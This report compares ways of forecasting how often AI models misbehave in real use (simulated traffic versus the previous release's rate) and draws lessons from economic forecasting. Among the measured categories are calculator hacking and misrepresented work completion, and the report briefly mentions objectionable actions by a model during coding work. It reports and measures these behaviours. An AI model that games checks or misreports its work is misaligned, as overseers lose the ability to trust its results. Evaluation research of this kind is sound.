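Harassment is a good example of such a bias. Simulation forecast 38.6 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1, 29.2 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. The real rates were 70.4, 56.0 and 63.4, so each forecast was between 52 and 58 per cent of the real rate. Simulation was still more accurate than persistence for GPT-5.1, with a factor error of 1.8 against 2.2, because the real rate had more than doubled from 32.0. For GPT-5.4, the real rate rose by only 13 per cent, so persistence was nearly right, while simulation was about as wrong as before.

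A fixed bias cannot explain all of simulation's errors. Simulation lost to persistence on three large changes, in calculator hacking, emotional reliance and mental health, though the last only just counts as large. All three rates rose, but simulation forecast rates below GPT-5.2's. The emotional reliance rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1, while simulation forecast 10.6, which would have led a developer to expect a small improvement on the last measured rate. Persistence also missed the increase, but it forecast no change rather than a decrease.

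Simulation's best result is in predicting whether a rate will rise or fall, which persistence doesn't do. Williams and colleagues checked whether the simulated and real rates moved in the same direction from one model to the next. Among changes of at least a factor of 1.5, simulation got the direction right 84 per cent of the time across all categories and releases. In the disallowed-content categories, which cover replies that OpenAI's content policies forbid, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92 per cent).

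When smaller changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 disallowed-content cases. In a forum post about the paper, Williams and colleagues give the 92 per cent figure and do not mention H1. The figure is good evidence that simulation picks up real differences between models. But only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, and the team made the other nine forecasts in retrospect.

Knowing whether a rate will rise or fall helps a developer decide where to look before a release, but it doesn't show how high the rate will be. For example, simulation correctly forecast that the extremism rate would rise, but its forecast of 1.3 was much closer to the previous release's rate of 0.9 than to the actual rate of 4.6.

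### The winner varied by release

Williams and colleagues list rates for nine disallowed-content categories at each of three releases, which lets us compare simulation with persistence for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as well. They do not score H1 for those earlier models, so the figures below are calculated from their rounded rates.

| Release | Categories simulation won, of 9 | Median factor error, simulation | Median factor error, persistence |
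|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

For GPT-5.1, simulation was clearly a better predictor than GPT-5's rates. Many rates had changed sharply since GPT-5, with hate rising from 11.4 to 38.0 per 100,000 turns and sexual content involving minors from 2.4 to 9.4. Simulation forecast 20.2 and 4.6, which were only about half the real rates but closer than the GPT-5 figures. Self-harm, whose rate barely changed, was the only category where the GPT-5 rate was the better forecast.

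For GPT-5.2, simulation was clearly worse than using the previous release's rates. It forecast 6.2 for violent wrongdoing when the real rate was 24.9, and 1.3 for self-harm when the real rate was 5.0. Its forecasts for harassment, violence and sexual content were also about half the real rate or less. The previous release's rates were off by a factor of less than 1.3 in four of those five categories, and by a factor of 1.7 for sexual content.

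The seven wins for GPT-5.4 overstate how well simulation did, because some were very narrow. For violence, simulation forecast 11.5, persistence forecast 11.4, and the outcome was 13.7. With margins this small, simulation could win most categories and still have a slightly higher median error. Summed over the nine categories, its NLL was better than persistence's by only 2.8 per 100,000 turns.

Simulation won 18 of 27 comparisons over all three releases, but the comparisons within a release are not independent. Their forecasts all come from the same model and pipeline, so one fault can spoil the forecasts for many categories at once, as seems to have happened with GPT-5.2. If each release counts as one trial, simulation has won two out of three, and a method with no advantage would do at least that well half the time.

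Simulation's results varied more consistently with the size of the change in rate. Simulation won 12 of the 13 comparisons in which the rate had moved by at least a factor of 1.5, but only 6 of the other 14. All three of its wins for GPT-5.2 were on the larger changes. Size of change does not fully explain the difference between releases, though. On the smaller changes, simulation won three of four categories for GPT-5.1 and three of five for GPT-5.4, but none of five for GPT-5.2.

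Ideally, a developer would know in advance whether the next release will resemble GPT-5.1, for which simulation predicted better, or GPT-5.2, for which the previous release's rate did. A company that judged the methods on GPT-5.1 alone would have switched to simulation and got worse predictions for GPT-5.2 than its old method would have given. Averaging the methods' results over past releases offers limited protection against this mistake because there are so few releases.

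The evidence for the two earlier models is also weaker because Williams and colleagues made those forecasts after the models had been in use, when they could have adjusted the pipeline, even unintentionally, to fit known outcomes. The poor results for GPT-5.2 suggest that they did little of this. Still, the GPT-5.4 forecasts deserve more weight because they are the only ones that nobody could have adjusted in this way.

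### Two weaker rivals

Simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, the test that OpenAI already used. For each release, the company collects difficult prompts from real use that led earlier models to misbehave, and reports how often the new model fails on them. The second hypothesis, H2, was that simulation would forecast real rates better than these results.

The test does not produce forecasts by itself, because failure rates on chosen prompts are far higher than in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues therefore estimated how the two were related. For each of nine disallowed-content categories, they fitted the line

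log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the difficult prompts and q is its rate in real use. They fitted each line to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's test result to read off a forecast. Three points are very few for a line with two unknowns, so a small quirk in one model's results could change the forecast a great deal.

Simulation was closer than the fitted line to the real rate in six of the nine categories and had the better average NLL. Nearly all of its lead came from three categories in which the line's forecasts were much too low. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, and the line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 turns, when the real rate was 11.4. For sexual content, the line forecast 53.9, and the real rate was 110.2. None of the models had failed on the extremism prompts, so those prompts could not distinguish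 one model from another. The line forecast 0.1 for that category, and the real rate was 4.6.

The sign-flip test gave p = 0.047 for H2, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory. After seeing the outcomes, they found an error in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Correcting it made that method stronger and reduced simulation's wins from eight to six, but it also meant the final analysis was no longer blind. The April analysis was blind and gave p = 0.006, but it used the faulty calculation.

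Challenging Prompts was a weak baseline. Summed over the nine categories, its NLL was worse than simulation's by 55 per 100,000 turns and worse than persistence's by 52. It predicted the direction of large changes correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about the rate expected by chance. Difficult prompts can still be useful for finding out how a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail because they are not a random sample of what people ask.

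The other alternative is to run the simulation on old public conversations from WildChat, which raised the average factor error from 1.75 to 2.44. The difference was consistent and very unlikely to be due to chance (Williams and colleagues report p = 0.00014). The WildChat simulation still correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

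Some errors were much larger than the averages suggest. Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat on a slightly different set of OpenAI models and found that 95 per cent of its forecasts fell within about a factor of 11 of the real rate. In six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as calculator hacking and misrepresented work completion, errors were about 37 times as large as in the rest. This is unsurprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

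For OpenAI, WildChat is a poor substitute for its own recent traffic or its last measured rates. But an outside auditor can't use persistence without the previous model's rate, which only the developer can measure, so even a rough simulation may be valuable to the auditor. If the developer published that rate, the auditor could use it directly as a forecast and to check the simulation.

### Forecasts for later releases

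In their forum post, Williams and colleagues say that safety evaluations should be forecasts with "post-release scorecards". OpenAI published simulated rates for GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, two days after the team first looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes, and warned that the pipeline was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. The pipeline changes mentioned earlier then made it impossible to compare those rates fairly with outcomes. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said it would make such comparisons a priority for future cards.

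Persistence, which uses the previous release's rate as the forecast, is easier to re-score later than simulation. If the developer changes its grader, it can run the new one over conversations from both models, provided it has kept them. To re-score an old simulation, it would also need the simulated replies, and regrading them would not correct a flaw in how they were generated.

The rise in seriously objectionable actions by GPT-5.6 Sol during internal coding work favours simulation over the previous release's rate, which would have predicted no increase. But OpenAI gave no rates for the internal traffic, so outsiders can't calculate how close either forecast came. OpenAI also didn't compare the Sol forecasts with outcomes when it reported the Astra simulation in September.

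Most of the evidence for and against simulation therefore still comes from GPT-5.4, with some from the two retrospective studies. All of it is based on one developer's models, traffic and graders.

Even a full set of outcomes for GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 might not show clearly which method is more accurate, because their forecasts hardly differ in many categories. Simulation forecast 56 harassing replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, and the last measured rate was 63.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5, which is close to a persistence forecast.

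OpenAI found four predicted changes in ChatGPT traffic that looked too large to be noise. Sexual content would rise by 40 per cent, while harmful mental health replies would fall by roughly 40 per cent, misrepresented work completion by about 30 per cent and concealed uncertainty by 10 per cent. OpenAI used a lenient threshold, under which up to one unchanged category in ten would appear to have changed, and did not adjust for testing many categories at once. If sexual content does rise by 40 per cent, the previous release's rate will be wrong by a factor of 1.4. Simulation's median error for GPT-5.4 was about as large, so simulation would have to be more accurate this time to do clearly better.

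## Why are no-change forecasts so hard to beat in economics?

Economists have compared their models with no-change forecasts, which simply repeat the last value, for more than forty years, and the models have often been less accurate. These comparisons used far more data than a handful of AI releases can provide. Economists have proposed several explanations, but not all of them apply to misbehaviour rates, so it matters which ones hold up when tested.

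### Exchange rates

The major currencies began to float against each other in March 1973, and by the end of the decade economists had several models of exchange rates. The models explained the rate between two currencies by differences between the two countries in money supply, national income, interest rates, expected inflation and, in one case, trade balances. They fitted the data of the 1970s reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested whether the models could also forecast exchange rates in months not used to fit them.

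They studied the dollar's rate against the pound, the German mark and the yen, and its trade-weighted average against ten currencies. They fitted each model to data up to November 1976 and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added the data for December, refitted the models and forecast again, repeating this each month to June 1981. They compared the models' forecasts with a forecast that the rate would stay where it was. This no-change forecast is the best one for a random walk, a series whose next value is its last value plus an unpredictable change, so economists often call the forecast "the random walk".

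Meese and Rogoff gave the economic models a large advantage. To forecast the pound a year ahead, a real forecaster using these models would have to guess next year's money supplies, incomes and interest rates, but Meese and Rogoff used the true values. In their main comparison, the models still failed to beat the random walk for any exchange rate at any horizon.

The table shows results for a variant in which price levels replaced money supplies. Errors are root mean square errors, roughly in per cent. This measure is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large misses extra weight. "Best model" is whichever of the three economic models had the smallest error in that case, which nobody could have known in advance.

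| Exchange rate | Random walk, 1 month | Best model, 1 month | Random walk, 12 months | Best model, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 3.17 | 3.31 | 12.98 | 15.25 |
| Dollar/yen | 3.70 | 3.70 | 18.31 | 20.55 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.56 | 2.57 | 9.96 | 12.28 |
| Trade-weighted dollar | 1.99 | 2.18 | 8.65 | 9.45 |

The random walk was also a poor forecast. Its error of 18 per cent over a year would make it little use to a company that earns its money in yen. Meese and Rogoff showed only that the models were not better than the random walk, not that the random walk was significantly better than the models. The GPT-5.4 test likewise supports only the conclusion that simulation was not better than persistence.

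They tried many alternatives, including other measures of money, slower adjustment, purely statistical models and combinations of forecasts. Some beat the random walk. For the yen-mark rate, one model had a twelve-month error of 16.0 per cent, compared with 19.4 per cent for the random walk. But with so many variants, horizons and currencies, a few were likely to win by luck, and none won consistently. Some pairs of forecasts beat the random walk when combined, but no pair did so for more than one exchange rate.

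The result has held up surprisingly well. *Exchange Rate Predictability* (Rossi, 2013) reviewed the later research and repeated many of the tests on newer data. It found that whether exchange rates can be forecast depends on the predictor, the horizon, the period, the model and the scoring method. The most promising predictors are a country's net foreign assets and those based on Taylor rules, which describe how central banks set interest rates in response to inflation and economic activity. Linear models with few estimated coefficients do best. But no predictor works for all countries and periods, and those that work usually do so only for a few countries and a short time.

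Moosa and Burns (2015) object in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle* that the random walk is unbeatable only on scores that depend purely on the size of the error. This is a fair point for anyone who needs to know which way a rate will move. For example, such a score would not capture simulation's success in predicting the direction of large changes.

### Do prices already contain the news?

An exchange rate is a price that traders set with the future in mind. If they expect a currency to be worth more next month, they buy it now, and much of the expected rise happens immediately. After that, the rate moves mostly because of surprises. Engel and West turned this idea into a precise result in 2005, which Rogoff (2008) explains and criticises in *Comment on "Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think"*.

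In a simple version, let s be the logarithm of the exchange rate and f the economic conditions that determine it, combined into one number. Then

s_t = (1 − b)(f_t + b E_t f_{t+1} + b² E_t f_{t+2} + …),

where E_t means "as expected at time t" and b is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If b is close to 1, current conditions have little weight and the exchange rate depends mainly on expectations about the distant future. Those expectations change only when there is news, so changes in the exchange rate are almost unpredictable.

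Suppose half of this month's change in f carries over into next month's change, and the rest of next month's change is a surprise. Past changes then explain 25 per cent of the variance in changes in f. With b at 0.98, the formula implies that they explain only about 0.013 per cent of the variance in changes in the exchange rate. In this example the economic model is exactly right and its inputs are fairly predictable, yet a forecaster who used it would have almost no advantage over a no-change forecast.

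This may well explain why exchange rates look so much like random walks, but not what Meese and Rogoff found. Their models were given the true values of future conditions, including the interest rates that reflect traders' expectations, so they didn't have to predict them. Rogoff points out that if a model still fits badly with those values, its coefficients must have shifted, its equation must be wrong, or it must have some other fault.

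The efficient-markets explanation also doesn't apply to misbehaviour rates. These rates aren't traded, so no market can build news about GPT-5.4 into the rate for GPT-5.2. If no-change forecasts are hard to beat here, the reason is different. This is mildly encouraging for simulation, because the efficient-markets argument doesn't rule out a better forecast.

### Inflation and the shrinking of real changes

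No-change forecasts have also done well for inflation, which isn't a price that traders can bid up today when they expect it to rise tomorrow. The main alternative is to forecast with the Phillips curve, which in its modern form is the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is below a certain level, the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), and to fall when unemployment is above it.

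In *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?*, Atkeson and Ohanian (2001) compared Phillips curve forecasts with the rule that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the past year. In US data from 1984 to 1999, none of the Phillips curve models was more accurate than this rule, and the models predicted whether inflation would rise or fall about as well as a coin flip.

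Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, report that the 264 versions Atkeson and Ohanian tried had root mean square errors between 0.99 and 1.94 times that of the naive rule. The best version therefore reduced the error by 1 per cent, and the worst nearly doubled it.

Forecasts that drew on expert judgement also failed to beat the naive rule. Atkeson and Ohanian examined the forecasts that Federal Reserve staff prepared for the committee that sets US interest rates. The staff used Phillips curve models among other inputs. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001), a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis account of the research, reports that the staff's errors from 1984 to 1996 were 1.01 times as large as those of the naive rule.

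The naive rule had not always performed so well. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, compared forecasts before and after 1984. The table gives root mean square errors, in percentage points, for forecasts of GDP price index inflation over the following four quarters. The last two rows are calculated from their published error ratios.

| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
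|---|---|---|
| Statistical model using past inflation only | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Phillips curve using unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| Same as the past year | 1.95 | 0.58 |

Inflation became easier to forecast after 1984. The Phillips curve forecast's error fell by more than half, but the naive rule improved even more, going from the worst of the three forecasts to the best.

To explain this, Stock and Watson split inflation into a trend and temporary noise. Each quarter, one shock moves the trend permanently and another affects only that quarter. They estimate that the permanent shocks were typically about 0.5 percentage points from the mid-1950s to about 1970, nearly 1.5 points from then until 1983, and less than 0.2 points after 1990. The temporary shocks stayed about the same size throughout. Once the trend hardly moved, a model had few lasting changes to predict, and its own errors mattered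 more.

The split also shows why the naive rule's four-quarter average suited the later period. In Stock and Watson's model, the best forecast is a weighted average of past inflation. In the 1970s, when the trend moved a lot, the best weight on the latest quarter was about 75 per cent. After 1984 it was about 35 per cent, with about 23, 15 and 10 per cent on the three quarters before it. The naive rule gives each of the last four quarters 25 per cent, which is fairly close to the post-1984 weights but far from those of the 1970s.

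Atkeson and Ohanian's rule therefore did well partly by luck, because of the period and forecast horizon they tested. For inflation one quarter ahead, its mean squared error after 1984 was 22 per cent larger than the statistical model's. Stock and Watson think it imprudent to adopt any rule with fixed weights, because the size of the permanent shocks could change again.

Small true changes are also the most natural explanation for why persistence did well with GPT-5.4, since several rates barely moved. The inflation research suggests that such results may depend more on the period than on the method.

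### When unemployment is far from normal

If no-change forecasts do well when changes are small, Phillips curve forecasts ought to do better in turbulent times. Stock and Watson tested this in a 2008 paper that compared 192 forecasting procedures on US data from 1953 to 2008. They found that the performance of Phillips curve forecasts was "episodic". The forecasts beat a good statistical benchmark in some periods and did worse in others, with little or no gain on average in the later years.

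The Phillips curve models were substantially more accurate than the benchmark when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points above or below its normal level, but less accurate when it was close to normal. Stock and Watson suggest that forecasters do better to leave unemployment out when it is near normal, because including it then adds estimation error and little information.

This resembles the GPT-5.4 test, where simulation usually did better on the large changes. But a forecaster can observe unemployment, at least roughly, before the inflation happens, while nobody knows how much a misbehaviour rate will change until afterwards. (Stock and Watson's measure of "normal" used later data, so they caution that their finding can't yet improve forecasts.) A developer would need a similar sign, visible before release, that the new model differs enough from the old one for simulation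 to be worth trusting.

### Share returns and the cost of estimation

In finance, the usual naive forecast of the equity premium (the return on shares minus the return on safe short-term lending) is the average premium over all past years, and researchers use it as the benchmark for their own predictions. Last year's premium would be a poor forecast because returns vary so much and one year's return is little help in predicting the next.

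Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, put the average US equity premium from 1872 to 2005 at 4.85 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 17.79 percentage points. If premiums in different years are unrelated, the typical error is about 17.8 percentage points when forecasting the long-run average and about 25.2 when forecasting last year's premium. The second error is larger because it combines the noise from two years. Last period's value is a sensible baseline only for series whose levels tend to persist, such as exchange rates and most misbehaviour rates.

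Welch and Goyal retested the predictors that earlier researchers had recommended, such as dividends relative to share prices, interest rates, inflation and corporate investment. At each date they fitted the model using only the data available by then, and compared its forecast with the average premium up to that date. They scored it by

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error) / (historical average's mean squared error).

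This measures skill as the improvement over a stated naive forecast, so it is negative when a model does worse than that forecast. Most models did poorly, and Welch and Goyal conclude that the models would not have helped an investor decide when to buy and sell.

Researchers then proposed new predictors, but these did little better. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) tested 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, on data through 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a significant relation to returns, even in the data used to fit the model. Half of the rest forecast poorly, though a small number still did reasonably well.

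Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* lists results from an earlier version of this research, with data to 2020. Out-of-sample R² was positive in only 16 of 54 tests, some of which used the same variable more than once. One monthly predictor explained 3.8 per cent of the variance in the data it was fitted to, yet its forecasts had a mean squared error 2.2 per cent larger than the historical average's. By contrast, a predictor based on company accruals (the part of reported profits that firms have not yet received in cash) reduced the mean squared error of annual forecasts by almost 17 per cent.

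A predictor can have a real relation to returns and still make forecasts worse, because the forecaster has to estimate the strength of the relation from limited data. As a rough rule, fitting k coefficients to n observations adds k/n of the noise variance to the mean squared error. The model beats the average only if

R² / (1 − R²) > k/n,

where R² is the share of the variance that the predictors would explain if the forecaster knew the true coefficients. With 50 years of annual data, a single predictor has to explain about 2 per cent of the variance to be worth using, and ten predictors together have to explain about 17 per cent. With 600 months of data, one predictor needs only about 0.17 per cent. But many of the monthly predictors that Welch and colleagues tested explained little more than that, or even less. A no-change forecast has no coefficients to estimate, so it never pays this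 cost.

Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested this explanation directly on exchange rates in *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models*. They took nearly all the coefficients from economic theory and earlier research instead of estimating them. They tried a wide range of plausible values, and none produced a model that beat the random walk at horizons under twelve months. Estimation error therefore can't be the main reason the models failed, though it may have made their forecasts worse.

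Simulation largely avoids the problem too, because it has no fitted coefficients. OpenAI's forecasts from difficult prompts were much more exposed to it, because they used lines fitted to three points each. A developer who tried to correct simulation's bias by fitting a formula to a few past releases would run the same risk.

### Relations that do not last

Welch and Goyal's results suggest that estimation error from too little data was not the main problem. If it had been, the models should have failed mostly in the early years, when there was least data to fit them to, and then improved. Instead they forecast poorly late in the sample. For many of the models, the apparent evidence in their favour came from the years up to and including the oil shock of 1973–1975. The relationships may have held for a time and then weakened, or they may never have been real.

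The Phillips curve shows a similar change. Clement reports that the relation Atkeson and Ohanian estimated from 1960 to 1983 data implied that unemployment of 4 per cent would raise the inflation rate by about one percentage point over the following year. From 1984 to 1999, the same unemployment rate implied a rise of only about a quarter of a point. A forecaster who kept using the earlier relation would have repeatedly predicted inflation that didn't arrive. The naive rule doesn't use such a relation, so it avoids this source of error.

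Still, unstable relations don't automatically make no change the best forecast. Meese and Rogoff considered whether oil shocks and new economic policies had shifted the coefficients of their exchange rate models. They noted that this would not necessarily explain why the random walk did better, unless the coefficients themselves wandered like a random walk. A forecaster might also adapt by giving recent data more weight, though their one attempt at this failed. (A later section covers what happens to different forecasts after a structural break, a lasting change in the process that produces the data.)

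Chance can also easily make a stable relation look unstable. In their 2008 survey, Stock and Watson discuss work by Clark and McCracken, who found that much of the Phillips curve's poor record could be consistent with a stable relation. The period from 1990 to 2003 contains only 14 separate one-year forecasts, so a comparison of their errors is very imprecise, and AI developers have fewer than 14 releases to compare.

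Forecasting by simulation depends on the relation between simulated and real rates staying the same from one release to the next. That relation has been steady for harassment, which simulation underestimated by about the same proportion each time. For violent wrongdoing, however, the forecast was a quarter of the real rate with GPT-5.2 and equal to it with GPT-5.4. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by four to correct for the GPT-5.2 error would have given about 64 per 100,000 turns, when the real rate was 15.9.

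### Oil prices and the choice of "last"

Oil prices are the clearest example of how hard no-change forecasts are to beat. *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (Alquist and Kilian, 2010) found that assuming the current price would not change tended to give smaller mean squared errors than using futures prices, which buyers and sellers agree on today for oil delivered later. A rival forecast can look better than it is when it is compared with a weak version of the no-change forecast.

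Studies of oil prices often use monthly averages, so the natural no-change forecast is that next month's average will equal this month's. Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil Revisited*, showed that a no-change forecast using the end-of-month price is much harder to beat. If a price follows a random walk from day to day, its latest value contains everything in its history that helps predict future prices, and averaging mixes that value with older ones.

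Suppose the oil price follows a random walk and its change over a month has a variance of 1. Using this month's average price to forecast next month's average gives a mean squared error of about 2/3, while using the last price of this month gives about 1/3. The root mean square error is therefore 29 per cent smaller with the last price, without any economic model. A model that used the latest price could beat the monthly average by that much and appear to explain something about the oil market, even if its whole advantage came from using the latest price.

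Economists have known since at least 1960 that monthly averages of a random walk seem partly predictable from their own past. Meese and Rogoff cite this result as their reason for preferring exchange rates from a single day. Stock and Watson make a related point about inflation, that a predictor can look good because the benchmark did badly.

OpenAI's persistence forecast for GPT-5.4 is also an average, so a rate from GPT-5.2's last days might have been harder to beat. But oil is an imperfect comparison, because its market price on a given day is known almost exactly, while a few days of conversations may contain only two or three cases of a rare misbehaviour.

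### Where other forecasts win

How hard a no-change forecast is to beat depends heavily on the horizon. In their study with imposed coefficients, Meese and Rogoff found that the exchange rate models appeared to beat the random walk when forecasting more than two years ahead. Rogoff links this to evidence that exchange rates drift back slowly towards levels that reflect the prices of goods in each country, with only about half of a deviation disappearing in two to four years. This drift is tiny compared with the noise over a month, but over several years it becomes large enough to help a forecast.

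Rogoff also describes an exception at shorter horizons. The Australian, New Zealand and Canadian dollars move closely with the world prices of the commodities those countries export, even in data not used to fit the relation. Models based on these prices seem to succeed because they use a strong and fairly direct cause, while the general models relied on weaker links between many variables.

Between 1985 and 2002, surveys of US households and professional forecasters nearly always predicted inflation better than the best purely statistical model, according to a comparison by Ang, Bekaert and Wei that Stock and Watson report in their 2008 paper. Ang and colleagues suggest that professionals recognise a change in the economy sooner than a statistical model, which needs enough new data first. Judgement did not always help, since the Federal Reserve's staff only matched the naive rule over a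 similar period. But it is one way to use information that has no past record in the data, such as a developer's knowledge that a new AI model had unusual training.

Combining forecasts has had mixed results. When Stock and Watson averaged many forecasts based on economic activity, the root mean square error for consumer price inflation was 14 per cent below that of their benchmark in 1977–1982 and 4 per cent below it in 1985–1992. After 1993 the averages no longer beat the benchmark, because the separate forecasts had all become worse than it. Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasts share, though it can cancel errors in different directions.

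Stock and Watson cite research by Diron and Mojon, who found that a constant forecast of 2 per cent beat the naive rule at predicting one measure of US inflation two years ahead from 1995 to 2007, though the naive rule was better at one year ahead. But Diron and Mojon chose 2 per cent after the fact, as a guess at the inflation rate that the Federal Reserve had been aiming for. The constant's success suggests that inflation tended to return to a stable level, but a forecaster in 1995 might not have known what that level was.

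Forecasting competitions provide broader evidence because they test many methods on many series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) compared 61 methods on 100,000 series from business, economics and other fields. Only one of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast, and none beat a simple average of three standard statistical methods. But the no-change forecast was far from the best. Most of the leading entries combined several methods, and the winner, a hybrid of a statistical model and a neural network, was nearly 10 per cent more accurate than the simple average.

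Machine learning did much better in the next competition, M5, which asked for forecasts of daily sales at Walmart stores. The winning entry was over 20 per cent more accurate than the organisers' best standard method. The data included tens of thousands of related series, along with prices and special events, so a model could learn from one product how another was likely to sell. A developer with twenty categories of misbehaviour and a few past releases has far less data from which to learn when rates will change.

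## Under what conditions is the last rate the better forecast?

The last rate is the better forecast when the typical change in the rate between releases is smaller than the simulation's typical error. Writing this condition as a formula shows which sources of error favour one method, which cancel out, and which a developer can estimate before a release.

### The condition

The formula is simplest when error is measured as the natural logarithm of the factor by which the forecast is wrong. A factor of 2 gives a log error of 0.69, and a factor of 3 gives 1.10.

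For one category of misbehaviour, let x be the logarithm of the old model's rate and y the logarithm of the new model's. The new rate is the old rate plus a change:

y = x + d,

where d has mean m and variance τ². The mean m is any general tendency for rates to rise or fall, and τ² is how widely the changes scatter around it. The simulation gives a reading of the new rate that contains an error:

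s = y + e,

where e has mean b (the bias) and variance σ² (the noise).

Persistence forecasts x, so it misses by d. Simulation forecasts s, so it misses by e. The average of a squared quantity equals its squared mean plus its variance, which gives an expected squared error of m² + τ² for persistence and b² + σ² for simulation. Persistence is therefore better on this score exactly when

m² + τ² < b² + σ².

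The result doesn't require the changes and errors to be independent or to follow a bell curve.

A simulation can lose this comparison and still be informative. Suppose rates typically change by about 35 per cent in no particular direction (m = 0, τ = 0.3), and the simulation reads about a third too low (b = −0.4) with a little noise (σ = 0.2). Persistence has an expected squared error of 0.09 and simulation one of 0.20, so persistence wins easily. But if the noise is unrelated to the changes, the simulated changes have a correlation of 0.83 with the real ones. (A later section considers how to use both forecasts together.)

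### The GPT-5.4 numbers

We can estimate all four quantities from the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues published, if we treat the twenty categories as draws from one distribution. This assumption is crude, because some kinds of misbehaviour probably change more than others.

| Forecast | Squared mean (m² or b²) | Variance (τ² or σ²) | Mean squared log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, all 20 categories | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
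| Simulation, all 20 categories | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Persistence, without calculator hacking | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Simulation, without calculator hacking | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

When all twenty categories are included, persistence (using the last release's rate as the forecast) had a lower total squared error than simulation. The square roots of the two totals correspond to typical errors of a factor of 2.1 for persistence and 2.4 for simulation. Simulation was slightly better on the geometric mean of the factor errors, but squaring gives large errors more weight.

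The last rate is the better forecast across all twenty categories, but simulation wins clearly when calculator hacking is excluded, with a typical error of 1.7 against 2.1 for the last rate. Calculator hacking supplies 61 per cent of simulation's total squared error, and it is the only category whose removal reverses the ranking. Simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns in that category, and the real rate was 35.2. A prediction of 3.3 would have been enough for simulation to win with all twenty categories included, a difference of three or four cases in a simulation of 200,000 turns.

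A simulation pipeline that occasionally misses by a factor of 21 has a large σ², and a developer who leaves out the worst miss will underestimate it. Leaving out that miss therefore doesn't show that simulation was the better forecast. The ranking should change only if the developer has good reason to think that it has fixed the fault. The ranking also depends on the score, since on negative log-likelihood persistence would be narrowly ahead even without calculator hacking.

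In the table, a fixed pipeline bias shared by all categories accounts for only 0.15 of simulation's error of 0.75. If OpenAI had known this bias exactly and removed it, simulation's error would have been 0.60, still slightly worse than persistence's. Most of the error came from scatter, with forecasts far too low for some categories and too high for others.

The same calculation for the nine disallowed-content categories shows how much both sides of the condition can move between releases.

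| Release | Persistence, mean squared log error | Simulation, mean squared log error | Simulation's average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.43 | 0.18 | 25% too low |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 30% too low |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 25% too low |

Extremism, which rose about eighteenfold from almost nothing, contributes a lot to persistence's figure for GPT-5.1, but the figure would still be 0.57 without that category. Simulation's average bias barely changed, but its scatter was more than five times as large for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-5.1. Rates also changed less with GPT-5.2, so both sides of the condition moved in persistence's favour.

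### Counting noise

So far the formula assumes that the developer knows the old rate exactly. In fact it has a count of K cases, and the logarithm of a count has a variance of about 1/K. The simulated rate also comes from a count, so the condition becomes

m² + τ² + 1/K_old < b² + σ² + 1/K_sim,

where m² + τ² and σ² now exclude counting noise. Noise in the new model's measured rate adds equally to both sides, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

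For hate, GPT-5.2's sample contained about 36 cases, which adds 0.03 to persistence's expected squared error. For extremism, it contained one or two cases, too few for the approximation to be reliable, but the noise is probably 0.5 or more. Averaged over the twenty categories, counting noise in the old rates accounts for roughly 0.06 of persistence's error of 0.58, and nearly half of that comes from extremism. If the simulation also used about 200,000 turns, noise in its counts adds about 0.07 to its error. The two amounts nearly cancel when the methods are compared, and chance in the counts is not the main reason for either method's errors.

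Counting noise could matter more elsewhere. With only four cases from the old model, it is about 0.25, nearly as large as simulation's whole error when calculator hacking is excluded. A simulation with five times as many turns would find about twenty cases if the rate were unchanged, and its counting noise would be only 0.05. But the developer could also grade five times as many of the old model's conversations, which takes less compute because the replies already exist. A larger simulation has an advantage only when old conversations are scarce, as with a new product or a model used for only a few weeks.

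Even a large simulation may contain few cases of severe misbehaviour. In OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra simulation, severe flags fell from 73 to 34. That is compatible with a true fall of about 30 to 69 per cent, even if counting noise is the only source of error.

### Changes in traffic hurt both forecasts

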